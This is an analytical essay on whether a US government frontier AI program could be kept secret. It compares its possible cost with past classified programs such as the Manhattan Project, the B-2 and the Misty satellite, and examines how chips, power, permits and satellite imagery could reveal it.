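On December 8, 2004, the committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, told the Senate that an unnamed program was "totally unjustified and very wasteful". The Congressional Record's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (2004) shows that Rockefeller, Wyden and two other Democrats refused to sign the final version of that year's intelligence bill because of the program. Wyden urged other senators to ask for a briefing, which suggests that most of them knew little or nothing about one of the most expensive items in the intelligence budget.

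Security officials had approved Rockefeller's remarks in advance, and he never mentioned a satellite. CBS News reported that outside experts quickly guessed the program was a satellite, partly because he had called it so expensive. Three days after the speech, Priest's story gave the public the details. Few kinds of intelligence program cost billions of dollars, so describing this one's cost was almost enough to identify it. A senator who complained today about an enormously expensive secret computing project would probably prompt similar guesses.

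The objections don't show that oversight had failed, because people could consider a program unjustified even if Congress had examined it properly, as House Intelligence Committee chairman Peter Hoekstra told UPI (2004). Thirteen other senators on the Senate Intelligence Committee accepted the final bill. Richelson told Democracy Now! (2004) that senators had objected publicly to secret programs before, but not regularly. In 2007, the Director of National Intelligence reportedly canceled what was probably the same satellite, as the critics had wanted.

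### What the same shares would buy today

The table applies each program's share of defense spending to a Pentagon budget of $1 trillion, which is between the roughly $890 billion that Congress authorized for FY2026 and the $1,072.7 billion in the Senate's draft bill for FY2027.

Misty's yearly cost isn't public, so its row uses an assumed peak of $1 billion to $2 billion, about a tenth to a fifth of the projected total. The F-117 row uses an average instead of a peak. The B-2 has two rows because Congress cut the program before it reached its planned peak.

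| Program | Total cost | Yearly cost | Share of defense spending | Same share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $1.9B–$2.2B | $0.9B at peak | 1.1% | $11B |
| F-117 | About $6.6B | $0.5B on average | 0.2% | $2B |
| B-2, up to mid-1989 | $23B | $2.9B on average | 1.1% | $11B |
| B-2, as planned | $70.2B | $7B–$8B at peak | 2.3%–2.7% | $23B–$27B |
| Misty, later generation | $9.5B projected | $1B–$2B at peak (assumed) | 0.2%–0.4% | $2B–$4B |

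A single $250 million training run is small compared with these programs. The same share of defense spending in 1944 would have been about $20 million, roughly a quarter of what the Los Alamos laboratory cost through 1945. A follower program, at $2 billion a year, is about as large relative to defense spending as the F-117 program, which the Air Force flew for seven years before publicly acknowledging it.

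Development at a leading lab's 2025 level of $7 billion a year would take a smaller share than the Manhattan Project did at its peak or the B-2 did on average up to mid-1989, so there is a precedent for keeping the details of such a program from the public for several years. The 2026 level of $25 billion would match the B-2's planned peak share. Nobody has shown that the government can keep a program of that relative size out of public debate, and the B-2's history suggests it would be hard.

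At its peak, the Manhattan Project's annual share of federal spending would equal about $70 billion today, and its share of the whole economy would equal more than $100 billion. Both figures are much higher than the $11 billion implied by its share of defense spending, because defense dominated the wartime economy. The larger figures are a better measure of national effort, but the share of defense spending is a better guide to how easily the money could be hidden in a military budget.

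Adjusting only for prices puts the peak year at about $14 billion, close to the figure based on the defense share. The whole project would cost roughly $33 billion in today's prices, slightly less than a one-gigawatt AI data center costs.

### How well does the analogy hold?

The Manhattan Project had advantages that a secret AI program would lack. Wartime appropriations were less itemized, and the intelligence committees did not exist until the 1970s. Patterson could ask a subcommittee to move money without telling it what the money was for. Today the Pentagon generally needs committee leaders' approval for funding changes above $15 million, and the law requires notice of new secret programs. During the war, the government could also censor the press. Edmondson tells a story in which Rayburn found a congressman who had been briefed on the bomb talking to a reporter, and persuaded the reporter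 not to write about it by appealing to the reporter's patriotism.

People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that nobody could keep such a secret now, because members would want the attention a leak would bring. She was less sure, because only a few senior members would hear about such a program, and in her experience they tend to be discreet. Misty is evidence for both views. The committees kept its details quiet through four years of disagreement, and then four members who had lost the argument made part of the dispute public.

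The B-2 and Misty are better guides to modern oversight. In both cases the cleared committees had the information, and the risk to secrecy came from a dispute about whether the program was worth the money. Wyden argued that other systems could match Misty's abilities at far less cost. Critics of a government AI lab could likewise argue that models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could match its abilities for far less, unless officials had a convincing reason not to buy one.

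The largest difference between AI and the earlier programs is that private companies have already paid for much of the work. The government ordered the bomb, the planes and the satellite itself, and none of them had a commercial version, so it had to pay for the factories, the research and the mistakes. With AI, an agency could rent computers or adapt an existing model for a small fraction of what the companies spent. The historical shares may therefore exaggerate how much a government would need.

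A commercial market also has drawbacks for a secret program. The Manhattan Project had a strong wartime claim on scarce workers and materials, but a secret AI lab would have to outbid companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Those companies' published accounts also give outsiders a rough idea of what frontier AI costs, while an ordinary member of Congress in 1944 had no similar way to estimate the price of an atomic bomb.

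The Manhattan Project also had a single concrete goal, and its funding fell as rapidly as it had risen, according to the Congressional Research Service. Stimson and Groves needed the arrangement with Congress to last only about 18 months after the first briefing. A lab that had to stay at the frontier would need more money every year, and each budget would give an unhappy official or legislator another chance to object.

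### The secrets that never came out

Historians can study only the secret programs that became known, so these programs are not a fair sample. Programs that were cheap, uncontroversial, or quietly canceled are more likely to be missing. The sample therefore probably makes exposure look more common than it is, and it cannot show how many programs of Misty's size nobody has ever mentioned in public.

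If the appropriators had accepted the Senate's first vote to cancel Misty, there might have been no speech and no newspaper story about its cost. Richelson describes the first Misty as one of at least two satellites developed in exceptional secrecy after the 1983 decision, and the public knows much less about the other.

The bias should be smaller for the largest programs. The Pentagon's classified budget for research and procurement was $19.7 billion in FY1988, which could not have paid for three programs at the B-2's planned peak. Some secret money may have been under other labels, but a second program as large as the B-2 would have taken a noticeable share of the remaining budget. A program the size of the F-117 would have taken less than 3% of the $19.7 billion, so dozens could have fit.

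## Would chips, power and buildings reveal a program that the budget conceals?

Outsiders would almost certainly find a new one-gigawatt AI data center, and probably a 100-megawatt one. They would have little chance of noticing a single training run on existing computers. At any size, they would find it much harder to learn what the computers were for.

### How many chips each program would use

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations per second. At $2.25 an hour, one H100 costs about $20,000 a year to rent. A follower program that spends $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year on computing could use roughly 55,000 to 105,000 H100s.

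*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's newer mix of chips needed about 109 MW for the same computing capacity. The table uses both rates for the three smaller programs and OpenAI's rate for the two larger ones. The table also compares each program with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

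| Program | H100-equivalents | Share of 20 million | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single training run, lasting three months | 50,000 | 0.25% | 55–65 MW |
| Follower program | 55,000–105,000 | 0.3%–0.5% | 60–140 MW |
| Development at a leading lab, 2025 | About 210,000 | 1% | 230–270 MW |
| One-gigawatt data center | About 920,000 | 5% | 1 GW |
| Development at a leading lab, 2026 | 1.4–1.7 million | 7%–9% | 1.5–1.9 GW |

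### Chip supply and sales records

A program with 100,000 chips would have had 0.5% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and one with a million would have had 5%. New chips take months to install, so probably only about 12 million to 16 million were running by then. A hundred thousand chips would be 0.6% to 0.8% of those, and a million would be 6% to 8%. The world's supply tripled during 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, a million chips would now be less than 2% of it.

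A fast purchase would stand out more. The five main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Buying 100,000 in one quarter would take 2% of those shipments. Buying a million would take 22%, and other large customers would probably notice delays in their own orders.

Public chip totals are too rough to reveal even the larger program by subtraction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company earnings, disclosures and analysts' estimates, and most of its figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. An error of just 10% in the world total would be two million chips.

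Tracing chips to their owners works better. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

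A secret program with 100,000 chips could easily have been part of that remainder, but one with a million would have needed nearly all of it, so a separate secret stockpile of that size is very unlikely as of 2025. But the tracing identifies who owns the chips, so it would miss a program that used a known company's computers.

The suppliers know much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a plan for enforcing it, argues that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centers need many other specialized parts, whose suppliers also keep records. These records would help a treaty inspector or a foreign spy, but the public can't see most of them.

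### Power, cooling and permits

At peak, cooling and other equipment add 20% to 40% to the power that a data center's computers use, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers.

| | 100 MW of computers | 1 GW of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the whole site | 120–140 MW | 1.2–1.4 GW |
| Homes that use as much power as the computers | About 79,000 | About 790,000 |
| Large cooling towers | 4–5 | 33–47 |
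| Water for cooling | About 2–3 million gallons a day | About 20–30 million gallons a day |

The cooling tower estimates come from one building at a Google site in Omaha, where seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, can remove about 210 MW of heat. The water estimates use the rates that officials planned for the NSA's data center in Utah. An air-cooled site would use far less water and would need rows of large fans instead of towers.

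Connecting a load this big to the grid requires the utility's help. A 2025 Utah law classifies customers that need at least 100 MW as "large load" customers, according to a briefing from the Utah Legislature. Thresholds in other states' laws and proposals go as low as 20 MW. The electrical equipment is also visible from space, since even free satellite images show the transmission lines that serve aluminum smelters and other plants with similar power needs.

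Commercial builders also have to apply for permits. Air quality permits are especially useful to researchers because nearly every data center has diesel generators for emergencies. The applications list the number and size of the generators, and some include the owner's name and blueprints. Generator capacity is often close to the site's peak power, but this is becoming less true of the largest sites.

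Records don't help much until somebody reads them. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah county OK’d a data center campus* (2026), neighbors complain that they were left "in the dark" about a project that would need up to 750 MW. But by September 2026 they were filling a town hall to oppose it, and the newspaper had published its location and power needs.

Federal construction projects appear in the budget. The Pentagon's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) requested $981.6 million for three NSA projects in Maryland and Texas, listing each by name and location. A secret agency's buildings can therefore be easier to track than its computers, which it may buy through a classified budget line.

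One exception is the "Unspecified Location" entry in the Pentagon's construction plan, with about $1.1 billion from FY2028 to FY2031. At Epoch AI's prices, that would pay for the buildings and power equipment of a roughly 90 MW data center, but not the chips. Nothing public suggests that the money is for computing, and it is far too little for a one-gigawatt site.

### Estimating a data center's size from above

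Epoch AI's researchers identify AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that warehouses can be just as large but usually have trucks and loading bays around the edges.

The researchers often start with a news story or a company announcement. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they looked through images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centers they came across while looking for a Meta one in Ohio.

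To estimate a site's size, they count the cooling units and measure the fans:

Power for the computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The researchers then calculate the number of chips by dividing the result by the power that each chip and its share of the other equipment would use.

The power estimates are fairly good. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. They expect an estimate of the computers' power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, so if the estimate were 100 MW, the true figure would probably be between 71 and 140 MW.

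Misidentifying equipment can cause large errors. One estimate put a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because one kind of cooling unit was mistaken for another. Using several sources helps catch such errors. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six separate estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

Computing capacity is harder to estimate than power because it depends on the type of chip a data center uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW two years later. Each megawatt would then support 2.7 times as much computing. The researchers usually infer the chip type from the owner and the opening date. They would have to guess the chip type at a government site that didn't disclose its chip purchases.

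Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had reported a share of 15% in July. Much of the missing capacity isn't secret. The project concentrates on large US sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it misses many sites below 100 MW. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that a 100 MW site doesn't exist, but much better evidence that a 1,000 MW site in the United States doesn't.

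Satellites can pick out much smaller buildings than the database includes. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an automated classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. That is only one study, and recognizing a data center in an image is easier than searching a whole country for one. Still, even the smallest program in the first table would need more than 50 MW if it had its own site.

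Foreign governments could probably do better than any of these researchers, because they can combine sharper images with intercepted messages and reports from spies. Chinese intelligence, for example, might know a lot about a building that the American public never noticed.

### The NSA's data center in Utah

The NSA never tried to hide the existence of its data center in Bluffdale, near Salt Lake City. It announced the site, on the Camp Williams National Guard base, when it awarded a contract for the utilities. Army Technology reported the planned floor space, the 65 MW power requirement and the names of the builders. About 145,000 people drove past each day on a highway with a clear view of the complex, according to the public radio station WFDD.

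The complex reportedly cost $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. The computers had 100,000 square feet of floor space, while generators, water tanks, offices and other support took up more than a million square feet. The NSA invited local data center operators to tour the complex during construction, but the guides kept them away from the computer rooms.

The NSA wouldn't disclose how many servers it had or how much data they could store. Outside estimates of the storage ranged from 5 zettabytes to 1 yottabyte, a 200-fold difference, even though all the estimators could find out the building's size and power supply.

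Reporters learned of problems during construction of the NSA's Utah data center. In 2013, The Wall Street Journal used unnamed sources and project documents to reveal ten electrical failures in 13 months that had destroyed equipment, according to Vermont Public's *NSA Says It Has 'Mitigated' Meltdowns At Utah Data Farm* (2013).

The Salt Lake Tribune then asked the city of Bluffdale for the center's water bills, and the city refused. Its attorney argued that someone could use the water records to work out the center's electricity use and therefore its computing power, Gizmodo reported. A state committee voted 5–0 to release the records.

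The bills showed that water use had peaked at 6.2 million gallons in July 2013, or about 200,000 gallons a day. Army engineers had predicted a million gallons a day. James Bamford, who has written several books about the NSA, told the Associated Press that the center was probably not fully running. That was a reasonable guess, but the bills couldn't show what the working computers were doing, and the NSA refused to say whether the center was open.

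The bills would be harder to get now. Bluffdale has since stopped letting the state committee hear appeals over its records, so anyone whose request the city council rejects has to go to court, according to KSL's *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*.

Public documents show that the site is still growing. The Pentagon's *FY 2027 Budget Estimates Military Construction, Defense-Wide* lists $50 million requested for FY2027 and $421 million planned for the next two years for another NSA building at Camp Williams. A public notice in May 2026, reproduced by SamSearch (2026), invited builders to compete for the work and gave a construction budget of $375 million to $475 million. The notice mentions offices, common areas and parking.

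The original 65 MW would power about 35,000 to 50,000 H100s, depending on how much of it went to cooling. Those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three to four and a half months. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the site this way. But the Utah building shows that outsiders can see a government site big enough for a single frontier training run without knowing whether such a run has happened.

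### Contractors, researchers and reporters

Companies like to advertise large projects. The engineering firm Jacobs still describes the Utah data center's cost, floor space and cooling plant on its website, in *Delivering resilient data center infrastructure to support Utah’s growing digital economy*. A contractor on a more secret project would presumably have to stay quiet, but if it were publicly traded, it would still have to publish accounts.

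Those accounts would reveal little about a program with 100,000 chips. Its servers and networks would cost about $2.6 billion at Epoch AI's prices. That is about 2% of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing in the nine months to October 2025, which was $111.0 billion according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales. Equipment for a million chips would cost $26 billion, or nearly a quarter of that revenue. Investors would want to know who was buying that much, even if they never found out what it was for.

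The staff might reveal more than the accounts. The Utah center needed only about 100 technicians, but a program that did its own research would need experienced AI researchers, few of whom work outside the leading companies. If 50 left those companies within a few months and stopped publishing, their former colleagues would probably talk about it. A single training run that followed a lab's existing methods would need far fewer people, and they might not have to change employers.

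Experts on AI treaties seem to trust whistleblowers more than career tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing an AI agreement and found that five included whistleblower protection, while only two called for monitoring where researchers work.

### What if the program uses commercial computers?

Almost all of these clues depend on buying chips or building something, so a program that used a company's existing computers would leave few of them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. A program using 100,000 H100-equivalents would take up 0.7% of the five companies' capacity.

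Outsiders already struggle to tell who uses commercial data centers. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but labels this "speculative". Its estimate of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 has a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. That interval spans 940,000 H100-equivalents, more than nine times the size of a 100,000-chip program.

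A much larger program would be harder to absorb. If OpenAI had given a million H100-equivalents to the government at the end of 2025, it would have lost 57% of its capacity. It would have had to delay its own models or limit its customers' use, and people would have talked about either. Large rentals between companies also tend to become public, as Anthropic's agreement to rent a SpaceX data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents soon did.

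The main objection to the commercial route is that secret work needs separate, accredited facilities. The spy agencies' chip shortage in 2026 suggests that this rule limits them in practice, because commercial data centers already had the chips they lacked. Creating secure space can also leave a public record, such as the $35.5 million entry in the Pentagon's construction plan for modifying secure facilities at an Army base in Alabama.

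This objection is strong if the training data is secret or the government wants to keep the model itself on a classified network. It is weaker if a company trains the model on ordinary data and later hands it over, because only the work after the handover would need accredited computers. The company's staff would know about the earlier work, and most of them might not have security clearances.

### Finding the building and learning its purpose

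The grades in this table are judgments based on the evidence above. They describe what the American public could learn without a leak.

| Program | Would outsiders find a new site? | Would they notice the use of existing computers? | Could they learn the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single training run | Probably, but few officials would build one for this | Very unlikely | Almost certainly not |
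| Follower program | Probably, within a year or two | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Development at a leading lab, 2025 | Very likely | Possibly, through staff or contracts | Only in general terms |
| Development at a leading lab, 2026 | Almost certainly | Likely, because of the effect on other users | They would suspect a frontier AI program |
| One-gigawatt data center | Almost certainly | Does not apply | They would know it was for AI, but not which kind |

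The size of a site partly reveals its purpose. A government building that uses 65 MW could be storing intercepted messages, breaking codes or running AI models. Few activities other than AI need a gigawatt of power for computers, so reporters would quickly guess the general purpose of a site that large.

Observers would still find it hard to tell whether the government was training a new model or running one it had bought, because the fans, generators and power lines outside would look the same. The site could also switch between the two without new construction.

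Learning more would probably take someone with inside knowledge. Anyone on the highway could see the NSA's buildings in Utah, and the water bills gave a hint of how heavily they were used. But the public learned much of what it knows about the agency's data collection from Edward Snowden, a former contractor.
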